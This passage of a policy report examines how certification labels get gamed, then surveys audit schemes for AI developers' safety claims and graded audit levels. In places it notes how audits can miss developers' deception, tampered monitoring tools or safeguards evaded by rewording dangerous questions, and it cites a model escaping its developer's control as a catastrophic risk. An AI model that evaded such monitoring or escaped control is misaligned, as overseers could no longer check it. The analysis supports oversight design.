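Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a plainer summary of the study, pointed out that certifiers who charge for each certificate get nothing for rejecting an applicant. They also lose the renewal fee if they revoke a certificate. TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

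TRUSTe had missed serious violations, though many complaints to such a body are surely groundless. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet after users complained, and found nothing wrong. The New York attorney general later sued the company, and it emerged that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

Payment by applicants can't be the whole explanation, since BBBOnLine also charged them, up to $7,000 a year. Edelman thought that the bureau's tradition of self-regulation and its local evaluators, who were closer to the applicants, protected it from the temptation to approve everyone. But its slow checks created a backlog. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the program to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. The bureau scrutinized the roughly 50,000 members of its other seal, for reliability, less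 closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy. Websites could get TRUSTe's seal with less effort, so they had little reason to wait for BBBOnLine's unless their visitors knew the difference.

Manufacturers also pay for Energy Star certification, but the certifiers need EPA's recognition, and DOE has tested labeled products itself. A certifier that approved every refrigerator would risk DOE finding the ones that didn't qualify. No comparable supervisor checked TRUSTe's members, and TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications.

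### A thousand missed rechecks

A website can change what it does with personal data the day after it gets a seal, so an annual recheck matters at least as much as the first review. TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every seal holder each year, but in November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these rechecks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 but, according to the law firm Hunton, kept recertifying clients whose websites still called it a nonprofit.

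The missed rechecks do not prove that any of those clients had broken the rules, and they may have been a minority of those due. If TRUSTe had kept about as many members as it had in January 2006, and each needed its own annual recheck, it would have owed nearly 11,000 over seven years and missed roughly one in ten. But TRUSTe could not catch a client's violations in a year when nobody checked, and skipping the review saved it money without losing the client's fee.

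TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed recheck and about what 25 clients would pay in a year at the top rate. It also had to give the FTC annual sworn statements. The FTC (2015) approved the final order after a public comment period. The order forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programs. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, this ban covers how often TRUSTe reviews its clients, and the order mentions no consequences for the companies that had displayed the seal without a recheck.

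## What the cases have in common and where they differ

TRUSTe's clients filled in a questionnaire, while DISH needed loan and management agreements with two companies less than three weeks old. The effort differed so much partly because the two certifiers checked very different things.

| Case | Aim | Criterion | Arrangement used | Who exposed or alleged it | Revision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
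| Veteran-owned and disadvantaged firms | Contracts go to firms that members of the group own and run | 51 percent ownership, plus control | Figurehead owners, pass-throughs | Rival bidders, GAO, insiders | SBA certificate for veterans' firms, records demand in 8(a) | Harder to invent a veteran owner; one pass-through scheme allegedly ran until 2025 |
| Spectrum auctions | Small firms enter the market | Low revenue, including that of any controlling company | DISH's 85 percent stakes in two new bidders | Losing bidders, nonprofit groups | Cap on credits, bans on joint bidding and separate applications | Credits fell from $3.6 billion to $0.54 million in a smaller auction |
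| South African scorecard | Black people gain wealth and control | Points, 25 of them for ownership | Shareholders without power or profits | Rivals, former directors, employees | Fronting became a crime | 60 cases waiting for prosecutors |
| Private and Canadian ownership schemes | Purchases reach firms that members of the group own and run | Proof of identity, majority ownership or votes, control | Suspected lending of status in a joint venture | Members of Parliament | NMSDC accepts 25 percent of the equity, with tests of the board and investor | 16 firms listed under that rule |
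| Sustainability labels | Buyers avoid supporting harmful groups | Conduct of the certified unit | Harm in sister companies, some allegedly hidden | NGOs, reporters, other B Corps | FSC's control test, B Lab's minimum requirements | Havas agencies lost the label; RSPO cleared First Resources of hiding companies |
| Energy Star and TRUSTe | Efficient products, trustworthy websites | Applicants' own figures and answers | None needed | GAO, Edelman, the FTC | Laboratory tests; an order against TRUSTe | Effect on compliance unclear |

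An arranged affiliation takes money and a willing partner, so applicants use one only when they can't simply assert that they qualify. The maintenance company in North Las Vegas needed no figurehead in 2009 because nobody checked its owner's claimed disability. An elaborate front is therefore partly a sign that the test already stops some false claims.

Evidence of gaming is weakest for the private and Canadian ownership schemes, where it consists mainly of critics' predictions about NMSDC and an unproven suspicion about Dalian.

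### What each revision changed

Some schemes keep the criterion but require stronger evidence that the applicant meets it. Energy Star did this with laboratory tests, and the SBA did it with its veteran certificate. Others test substance by changing the criterion from who holds the shares to who makes the decisions, as the FCC does with its six factors and South Africa does by defining fronting by its effect. Others widen the unit of assessment to include sister companies, as FSC does with its control test and B Lab did when it ruled out all of Havas.

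The SBA and Energy Star both check compliance after the award, the SBA by demanding records and Energy Star through annual retests. South Africa increased penalties, while the FCC reduced the potential benefit by capping the credit that one bidder can receive.

In 2010 testimony on the veteran program, GAO argued that prevention and monitoring do not work unless the government also prosecutes, suspends or otherwise punishes the firms it catches.

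Some revisions loosened a test instead. To help small firms raise money, NMSDC lowered the equity that minority owners must keep, the SBA listed vetoes that an investor may hold, and the FCC let small firms lease out more of their spectrum. An investor who supplies most of a firm's money also gains power over it, so loosening a test to allow more outside capital also makes it easier for fronts to qualify.

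### When a front pays

A simple model shows how these revisions affect an applicant's choice. Suppose a label is worth V to the applicant, genuine compliance costs C, and a front costs f. The certifier detects a front with probability p, and the applicant then loses the label and pays a penalty F.

Genuine compliance pays V − C.

Fronting pays V − f − p(V + F).

With V = 10, C = 6, f = 1 and F = 10, genuine compliance pays 4 and fronting pays 9 − 20p. Fronting is the better choice when p is below 0.25, or in general when

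p < (C − f) / (V + F).

The model describes firms that would have to change something to qualify. A company that a disabled veteran already runs has a C close to zero, so it gains nothing from a front.

If the scheme adds paperwork that costs every applicant 5, a genuine firm with C = 6 loses 1 and leaves. A front gains 4 − 20p, which is still positive if p is below 0.2. Unless the paperwork also makes fronts easier to detect, it drives out firms that would have changed to qualify and keeps many that only pretend to change.

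The next table changes one thing at a time. The sizes of the changes are invented, so only their directions matter.

| Revision | Change in the model | Compliance pays | Fronting is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 | 0.25 |
| Better proof | f rises from 1 to 3 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Test of substance | p rises, but the certifier wrongly refuses one honest firm in ten | 3 | 0.30 |
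| Wider unit | C rises from 6 to 8 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Checks after the award | p rises | 4 | 0.25 |
| Heavier penalty | F rises from 10 to 30 | 4 | 0.125 |
| Smaller prize | V falls from 10 to 8 | 2 | 0.28 |

Widening the unit by itself makes fronting more tempting, because it costs more to keep ten plantations clean than two. A family that had no reason to hide its other eight plantations now has a reason to. This is why it matters that FSC's presumptions about relatives, loans and shared managers raise p at the same time.

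A smaller prize also makes fronting more attractive relative to honest compliance, because an honest firm loses the whole reduction for certain, while a front loses it only if it would have escaped detection. The smaller prize does deter companies that could never qualify honestly, since their only alternative is to stay out. For them, fronting is worthwhile when p is below (V − f) / (V + F), which falls from 0.45 to 0.39 when V drops from 10 to 8.

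DISH was in that position, because it could not have become a small company at any price. The discount was worth about $3.33 billion, and DISH paid about $0.52 billion after the defaults. Leaving out the cost of setting up the arrangement, the break-even probability is

3.33 / (3.33 + 0.52) ≈ 0.87.

On those figures, the attempt was worth making unless DISH thought the FCC was more than 87 percent likely to refuse. The true threshold was probably lower, because DISH could not have known in 2014 that a later auction would cover the rest of its liability. The FCC's cap is well suited to deterring this kind of applicant, because it reduces what a bidder seeking billions can gain without affecting most small firms' credits.

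Heavier penalties cost an honest firm nothing as long as nobody punishes it by mistake, which makes them look like the best option in the table. But F is what a firm expects to pay in practice, and South African fronts have had little reason to expect the statutory maximum. In the veteran program of 2009, a firm that lost a bid protest could even keep its contract. If a front keeps the full value of its status after detection and pays no penalty, it earns 9 whatever p is. Government Executive's *GAO finds extensive fraud in disabled veteran-owned small biz program* (2009) reports that the firms GAO investigated had also received $300 million in reserved work from other small-business programs, three times what they had received in veteran contracts, so losing veteran status alone would have left them much of their business.

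The model assumes that firms know p, choose once and care only about money. It also takes the wording of the test as fixed, although applicants and their lawyers adapt to each new wording.

### Rules, standards and creative compliance

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares two ways of writing a legal command. The content of a rule, such as "at least 51 percent of the shares", is set before anyone acts, whereas an official decides the content of a standard, such as "control in fact", when applying it to what somebody did. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply and make it harder for people to know in advance how the law will treat them. A rule is therefore preferable when many similar cases will arise, and a standard when cases are few and varied.

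The schemes roughly fit this pattern. A state that certifies over a thousand transport contractors relies heavily on share percentages and checklists. The FCC had 70 qualified bidders in Auction 97 and billions of dollars at stake, so it was practical for the agency to read each winner's contracts. But Kaplow's comparison mainly concerns the cost of information, so it gives less guidance on an applicant that learns the rule perfectly and rearranges its affairs to satisfy it.

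The sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, uses the term "creative compliance" for satisfying the letter of the law while defeating its policy. This is narrower than nominal compliance, because people who use it can defend what they did as legal. Hedman's forged signatures would not count, but DISH's disclosed contracts come close.

Her main example is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. British companies had to include their subsidiaries' debts in their accounts. The Companies Act 1985 defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled the composition of the board. A parent could split a new company's equity equally with its bank, taking ordinary shares while the bank took preference shares. Each appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each and the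 bank's had one. The parent therefore controlled the company, but the company met neither part of the definition, so its debts stayed out of the parent's accounts.

In 1989 Parliament added a broader definition based on whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies responded by setting up deadlocked joint ventures, in which two parents each held 50 percent and both claimed that neither was in control. FSC's older policy had a similar gap at 50 percent.

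McBarnet also explains why tests of substance tend to turn into rules. Companies ask how a principle applies, the regulator answers with examples, and lawyers then treat the examples as the new boundary. A British accounting standard that required companies to report the substance of their transactions took nine years and four drafts, and was published with detailed examples. Even a regulator's failure to challenge a practice can look like approval. DISH's lawyers had done something similar when they took clauses from contracts that FCC staff had approved without giving reasons. FSC runs the same risk because, less than three years after its control test took effect, it published thresholds such as a 30 percent family stake. A group's lawyers now know that a 29 percent stake might avoid a finding of control. FSC treats the thresholds as indicators, so reviewers who are willing to look past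 them still can.

Regulators are often unwilling to act against creative compliance. By 2001 the panel that enforced British accounting standards had never used its power to override literal compliance in order to stop creative compliance. It had used the substance standard once, against a small company. McBarnet and her colleague Christopher Whelan thought the panel feared that losing in court would expose the limits of its powers. An untested power may deter companies for a while because they can't tell how far it reaches, but McBarnet warns that the effect fades if the regulator never acts.

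Kaplow and McBarnet treat the clarity of rules differently. Honest firms can learn what to do from a clear rule, such as the SBA's subcontracting limit, but dishonest firms can also learn from it what to avoid.

McBarnet draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants, regulators and companies in Britain and Australia. Her account shows how well-advised companies work around a test, but not how many do. It also applies less to people like the restaurant owner in Pennsylvania, whose front took little legal ingenuity. Her remedy is to change attitudes so that people think it shameful to defeat a law's purpose. In the model, shame would raise f at no cost to honest firms, but a certifier has few ways to instill it.

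### Designing a test that applicants will try to cheat

In *Test Design under Falsification*, the economists Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) find that if a certifier expects applicants to falsify their results, the best test sets its pass mark above the true standard.

Suppose a certifier scores firms from 0 to 100 on how far a qualifying owner runs the business, and wants to approve those whose true score is 50 or above. Firms can exaggerate their scores, but each added point costs them 4 percent of what approval is worth. If the pass mark is 50, a firm at 30 can fake the missing 20 points for 80 percent of the value of approval, so it does. If the pass mark is 75, a firm at 49 would need 26 points, which would cost more than approval is worth. A firm at 60 would need only 15 points, at 60 percent of the value, so it exaggerates and passes. The higher pass mark leads the certifier to approve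 the right firms, but only because qualifying firms with true scores below 75 exaggerate.

If exaggeration costs only 1.6 percent of the label's value per point, the firm with a true score of 49 can reach even a pass mark of 100 for about 82 percent of that value, so the pass mark will not deter it. If applicants are spread evenly over the scale, the best test approves this firm about 18 percent of the time when the firm reports its true score, so the firm gains nothing by lying. If falsification costs nothing, the certifier can learn something useful only by detecting it. Falsifying answers to TRUSTe's questionnaire cost almost nothing.

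The result assumes that the certifier commits to its test in advance, knows what falsification costs, and faces applicants for whom larger falsifications cost more. Emissions tests, the paper's example, may meet these conditions. Ownership tests fit them badly, because a figurehead with 75 percent of the shares need not cost much more than one with 51 percent if a side agreement returns the profits to the real owner. A public agency would also have trouble defending a policy of approving unqualified firms at random. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) points to an alternative, a decision rule under which nobody gains by falsifying, which spares applicants the cost of doing so.

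Some schemes scale the reward to the applicant's score instead of granting a pass or fail. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that the designer of such a scheme should give the data less weight than its predictive value would justify. In their illustration, a designer who doesn't expect gaming adjusts the reward one for one with the measured score, and applicants respond by inflating their scores. If the designer keeps re-estimating, the reward settles at 0.7 for each extra point of score, which matches the 0.7 of a point of real quality that the extra point then predicts. The designer does better to commit to 0.6. Applicants then inflate less, and each extra point predicts about 0.75 of a point of real quality. The designer must still keep the reward at 0.6, because raising it to match would bring the gaming back.

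This supports giving fewer points for black ownership in South Africa, where the draft codes would make a high percentage more valuable. It rests on different assumptions from the model that gave reason for caution about smaller prizes, so the two need not conflict. Frankel and Kartik use linear rewards, judge the scheme only by its accuracy, and treat manipulation as pure gaming. Nobody in their model drops out or sells shares to real black investors because of the reward. In practice, cutting the points weakens the incentive to make such sales, which matters to a government that wants to change ownership and not only measure it.

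Commitment also matters for checks after a certificate is awarded. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study an employer who can keep a worker on probation, at a cost, while testing whether he is good or bad. A bad worker can pay to fake good results, which limits how intensively the employer can test without provoking manipulation. If she can't commit to future tests, she either decides correctly after a costly delay or decides at once and risks a mistake. If she can commit, she keeps the test constant throughout probation, even when she is nearly certain which type he is. TRUSTe promised to recheck websites every year but skipped more than 1,000 of those checks. However, an employer suffers from her own mistakes, while TRUSTe kept collecting fees. The paper also assumes that the worker's type is fixed, whereas a website can change its conduct overnight.

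### Who exposed the gaming, how long revision took and what it cost

Rivals complained in the veteran, spectrum and South African cases, where a front took a contract or license that somebody else wanted. Rivals know what a job should cost, but they can't see a competitor's accounts, and they gain from false accusations as well as true ones. No competitor loses a particular contract when a hidden subsidiary clears a forest, so it was NGOs and reporters who investigated First Resources, and they had no power to demand documents. Official auditors usually do, but they visit rarely.

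Insiders supplied some of the most direct evidence. Hidro-Tech relied on two men who had left Viking's group, and The Gecko Project relied on 14 former workers. The two whistleblowers in the Broadway case will share about 17 percent of the settlement. Such a reward raises p without adding paperwork for applicants, although it will attract some groundless claims and must be paid out of a settlement. A private label could not offer a comparable reward unless it collected penalties.

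Energy Star and the FCC revised their rules fastest. Energy Star began requiring laboratory tests 16 months after its two agencies agreed on them, and the FCC rewrote its auction rules within a year of Auction 97. Veterans' firms did not need a certificate for every reserved contract until January 2024, 14 years and two more acts of Congress after GAO's report. South Africa created the new crime five years after Hidro-Tech's evidence and opened the commission three years after that. Organizations that can change their own rules have an advantage, but this doesn't explain all the differences in speed, since FSC can change its own rules and still took 14 years to get from its first policy to a test of control.

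For honest applicants, the main burden of the veteran certificate was the wait. According to *A Game-Changer for Veterans* (2025), based on an interview with the SBA's administrator, more than 2,700 applications piled up and processing took 80 days before the agency cut it to 12. SBA (2026) blames the delays on the previous administration, which it says diverted staff to 8(a) approvals. A new firm can't bid for reserved contracts while it waits, and the SBA doesn't count that lost work in its estimate of what applying costs. A 12-day wait is much easier on applicants, but it gives an examiner little time to find out who runs the business.

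Other schemes imposed different burdens. Energy Star manufacturers pay for laboratory tests, NGLCC applicants may have to hand over medical records, and the four Havas agencies lost a label because of a client that none of them served.

### Whether the revisions reduced gaming

Measuring the effect of a revision requires estimates of how common gaming was before and after it. The SBA's removals, South Africa's complaints, the auction credits and Energy Star's submissions are easier to count, but none of them gives a rate of gaming. FSC, RSPO and B Lab act largely on the cases that campaigners bring them.

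Of the six cases, the inspector general's 2011 random sample of veterans' firms comes closest to a measurement. Of the 14 firms that had passed VA's first check, 71 percent were ineligible, compared with 79 percent of the other 28. Chance could easily produce a gap that small in a sample of this size, so the figures are not good evidence that the check helped.

The SBA could draw a similar sample from the firms that now hold its certificate. It would need to use the same definition of eligibility and investigate as thoroughly as the inspector general did in 2011, because a more thorough review could find more fronts even if fewer existed.

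## Audit and label schemes for AI developers' safety claims

An AI developer's safety claim may concern a model's dangers, the safeguards around it, or how the company decides what to release. Outsiders have few ways to check such claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. When a developer does give an assessor more access, the developer can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

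By late 2026 several governments, standards bodies and companies had set up or promised outside checks of AI developers' safety claims. They differ in what the outsider tests, who wrote the criteria, whose evidence counts, who pays, and which company or product the result covers. Of the main schemes, only ISO/IEC 42001 gives a developer a certificate to show its customers, and that certificate describes how the company manages AI, not its models.

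### Certifying how a company manages AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to control its work with AI. The organization must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself, and correct problems. Any organization that develops, supplies or uses AI can apply for certification, so a hospital and a frontier developer (one that builds the most capable general-purpose models) can hold the same certificate.

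Certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. The applicant hires and pays the certification body, which reads documents, interviews staff and looks for records showing that people follow the procedures, so most of the evidence comes from the applicant. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter audit each year, and covers only the activities named in its scope. A developer could certify the team that runs its chatbot but not the team that trains new models. In 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the certification bodies, including what their auditors must know.

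None of this shows that a model is safe. Suppose a developer's procedure is to ask each new model 200 questions about making pathogens and hold back its release if it gives useful help on more than ten. A new model helps with eight, a manager signs the form, and the company releases the model. An auditor who saw the form and the test results could properly conclude that the procedure worked. But the audit would not show that ten was a safe limit, that the 200 questions included the dangerous ones, or that a skilled user couldn't get more help by rewording them. The company sets the limit, though the auditor can object if the risk assessment is missing or plainly careless.

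A tester of the model itself would write new questions, try to get around the safeguards, and report what the model did. The result could be good or bad regardless of how well the company is managed. Energy Star's laboratories can determine whether a refrigerator qualifies because they measure its electricity use against a published limit, but there is no agreed limit on how dangerous a model may be.

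A management certificate still has some value because it makes named people responsible for decisions and leaves records that an investigator can use after an accident.

### Britain starts with the auditors, Europe with the developers

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in Britain's market for AI assurance, the business of evaluating AI systems and vouching for them. It describes the quality of their services as unclear. Some certificates of competence exist, but no accredited organization issues them.

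To improve this, the government considered registering or certifying individual professionals, putting a quality mark on particular methods such as a bias audit, or accrediting whole firms. It chose to work toward the first and judged the market too immature for the other two. A quality mark for methods might also have implied that experts agree on the right methods when they don't. A consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that assurers need, and list the information they require from clients, who often withhold it for commercial reasons. An £11 million fund will support new ways of testing. The roadmap does not cover the certification of AI products, so it creates no test or label for developers.

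The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. A signatory writes its own safety framework, decides what level of risk it will accept, tests each model, and reports to the European Commission's AI Office.

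The code also asks for tests by independent outside evaluators, whom the developer appoints. The developer may go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code comes closer to testing the product than ISO/IEC 42001 does, although much of the evidence still comes from the developer. The Commission lists the signatories publicly but gives them no seal, and signing the code does not show how a particular model performed.

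### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Comparable laws in California and New York do not require them, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audit duty applies to a developer of such a model if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A developer with $50 million in revenue is covered if its parent earns another $460 million. The FCC treated DISH's revenue the same way.

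From January 1, 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute, in certain ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The Act's examples include expert help with biological weapons and a model that escapes its developer's control. An outside auditor must check each year whether the developer has complied. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty begins.

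The state lists ten subjects that the framework must address, but the developer defines the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. The auditor therefore checks the company partly against the company's own rules. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model. An Illinois audit could therefore resemble an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, except that the developer can't opt out and the law specifies what the framework must cover.

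The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. Illinois does not license the auditors. They need only "demonstrated competence" and experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also disclose the audit's methods and the auditors' conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. These give outsiders more to read than a seal would, but developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, which could include the evidence behind the auditor's conclusion.

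A developer that skips the audit, misleads the public about its framework or fails to follow it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The Act also protects safety staff who report violations to the authorities, but they get no share of the penalty, unlike the whistleblowers in the Broadway case, who will receive one.

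From January 2027, a year before the Act's audit requirement takes effect, large developers must file a statement of who owns them. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or has held one in the past five years. It must file again each year and whenever a frontier model changes owners, so the state will have some record of models that move from one company to another.

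A developer may follow a federal law or guidance document instead of the Illinois Act if the state has designated it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal document must require independent audits at least as strict as the Act's.

### What California dropped before passing its laws

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, and both differ a good deal from their drafts. Drafts of SB 813 would have let private bodies, approved by the state's attorney general, certify AI models as safe. Under one draft, a developer whose certified model hurt someone could have used the certificate as a defense in court. A later draft weakened this defense to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut.

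The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), includes neither the certificate nor the legal protection. It requires California's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 1, 2028, for recognizing "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit done to a standard identified under the law, but the audit doesn't decide the case. The agency must also announce that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, so it could be in force for up to a year before the criteria exist.

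Auditors who want this status propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply. The company they assess may pay them market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. Their operations and management must also be independent of that company and its affiliates. An assessment can cover a particular model or system, so this is one of the few schemes that might produce a judgment about a product. Whether it does will depend on the criteria and on whether developers volunteer.

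The second law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without joining a state registry. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of SB 813 had defined the same term as an audit of whether a model met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security, so California's definition moved from the product to the company's procedures.

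The text of *AB 1405* published by CalMatters (2026) bars a registered auditor from auditing its own work. The auditor may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the client, was materially involved in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. Its staff may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. The enacted law omits an earlier draft's ban on working for the client for a year after the audit, so an auditor could hope for a job with the client during the audit and discuss it once the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

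The auditor must tell the client what it didn't assess and where it lacked access or evidence, which would help a reader judge the result. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone but the client, and neither has to publish it. The nearest thing to a public mark in either law is the registration number that auditors must print on their advertisements. That number belongs to the auditor, and the state's website carries a disclaimer that registration isn't an endorsement.

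### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord is one page long, and the president called the approach "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

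Under the accord, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and to prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to work out standards, so for now each can choose its own outside auditor or evaluator and much of what they examine. The accord is also not legally binding, so it could not replace an Illinois audit.

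Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who are present when managers decide to release a model can learn things that an annual auditor has to reconstruct from records. However, evaluators admitted under a pledge have no legal right to be there, and the protection they offer depends on what the developer lets them see and publish.

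### Four levels of confidence in an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of AI developers that examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model that only employees use can also do damage and a good result for one product may not hold for the rest. Auditors would verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

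The proposal grades each audit from AAL-1 to AAL-4, where AAL stands for AI Assurance Level. The grade measures how far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards were very poor. If a developer advertised "AAL-3" without the findings, customers would learn how thorough the audit was but not what it concluded.

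| Level | Access | What the level adds | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Independent tests for dangerous abilities, usually over a few weeks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one in use | Secret training runs; problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
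| AAL-3 | All models in full, training data, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Monitors the company for years and accounts for its computing power | Tampered monitoring tools; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | The above, plus computing hardware and logs that reveal tampering | Several independent teams look for active deception, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

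Suppose a developer claims that nobody, including its own staff, can use its newest model without the filters that block help with cyberattacks. At AAL-1, auditors could test how well the filters work on the versions they receive, but they would have to take the company's word about its staff. At AAL-2, they could interview engineers and read decision records, and might learn that a research team has an unfiltered copy, but they would miss it if that team fell outside their sample. At AAL-3, they could examine any team and watch how the company used its computers. At AAL-4, they would assume that the company might be hiding a copy and inspect the chips for signs of it.

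The boundary between AAL-2 and AAL-3 matters most for nominal compliance. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can catch mistakes and sloppiness, and AAL-2 audits can also catch a company that reports only its favorable test results. But at both levels the auditor assumes that the developer isn't systematically deceiving them. An auditor who assumes this can miss a lot, as the forged signatures at Hedman's company show.

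AAL-1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI, although some other industries would not call such a brief review an audit. It recommends AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers and projected that this level would become feasible by mid-2026. If large investments began soon, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year. The paper describes these dates and costs as uncertain, and the two upper levels depend partly on tools that researchers have not yet developed, such as a reliable way to prove which training runs a company has carried out.

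Audit findings would also expire, because a developer can alter a model days after an auditor tests it. Each report would list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and a conclusion would lapse once its conditions were no longer met. Routine monitoring would continue between full audits, and a major release or serious incident would trigger a new review.

### Who may audit, and who may pay

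The proposal's independence rules become stricter with each level. In general, auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, work under standard terms so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between the industry and audit work. AAL-1 would require little more than ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. An AAL-2 auditor would need accreditation, published terms of engagement, a cooling-off period, and enough other income not to depend on one client.

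At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditor, and an oversight body would receive the full reports and could inspect the audit itself. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement, partly because some of the information could bear on national security. The paper also calls for a body to audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

The enacted laws in Illinois and California require less. Both let the developer pay the auditor and ban only fees that depend on the result. Illinois has no cooling-off period, and California's applies only to people who join the auditor from the client. A developer could therefore satisfy Illinois law with an auditor who wasn't independent enough for AAL-2. Illinois also doesn't specify an assurance level, and its maximum penalty for a first missed audit is about what Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2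 audit would cost.

Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that could sell or carry out such audits, including Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. They therefore have an interest in a larger auditing market, although they also argue for rules that would make the work harder to get and keep. Government auditors would have different incentives, but the authors doubt that governments alone have the expertise or can move fast enough.

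### Labels, duties and promises

The table sorts the schemes by their status in late 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 is the only public label among them, and Illinois has the only law that requires developers to undergo regular independent audits.

| Status | Scheme | What the outsider checks | Public label or audit duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | ISO/IEC 42001, with ISO/IEC 42006 for certifiers | A company's management system | Public label for the organization |
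| In force | EU code of practice | The most capable models, with exceptions | No label; signatories commit to outside testing |
| Enacted, not yet applied | Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework, from 2028 | Audit duty, no label |
| Enacted, not yet applied | California SB 813 | Risks of a system or model, if its developer volunteers; criteria due by 2028 | Neither |
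| Enacted, not yet applied | California AB 1405 | Internal controls, by registered auditors only from 2029 | Neither; a registry of auditors |
| Proposed or promised | UK assurance roadmap | No developers; it aims to set standards for assurers | Neither |
| Proposed or promised | White House accord | Each signatory's controls and monitoring | No label; a voluntary promise of audits |
| Proposed or promised | Embedded evaluators | Work inside the developer, on terms it agrees to | Neither; a company pledge |
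| Proposed or promised | AAL-1 to AAL-4 | Models and the company, in more depth at each level | Neither; a grade for the audit |

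## Whether AI safety labels would be gamed in the same way

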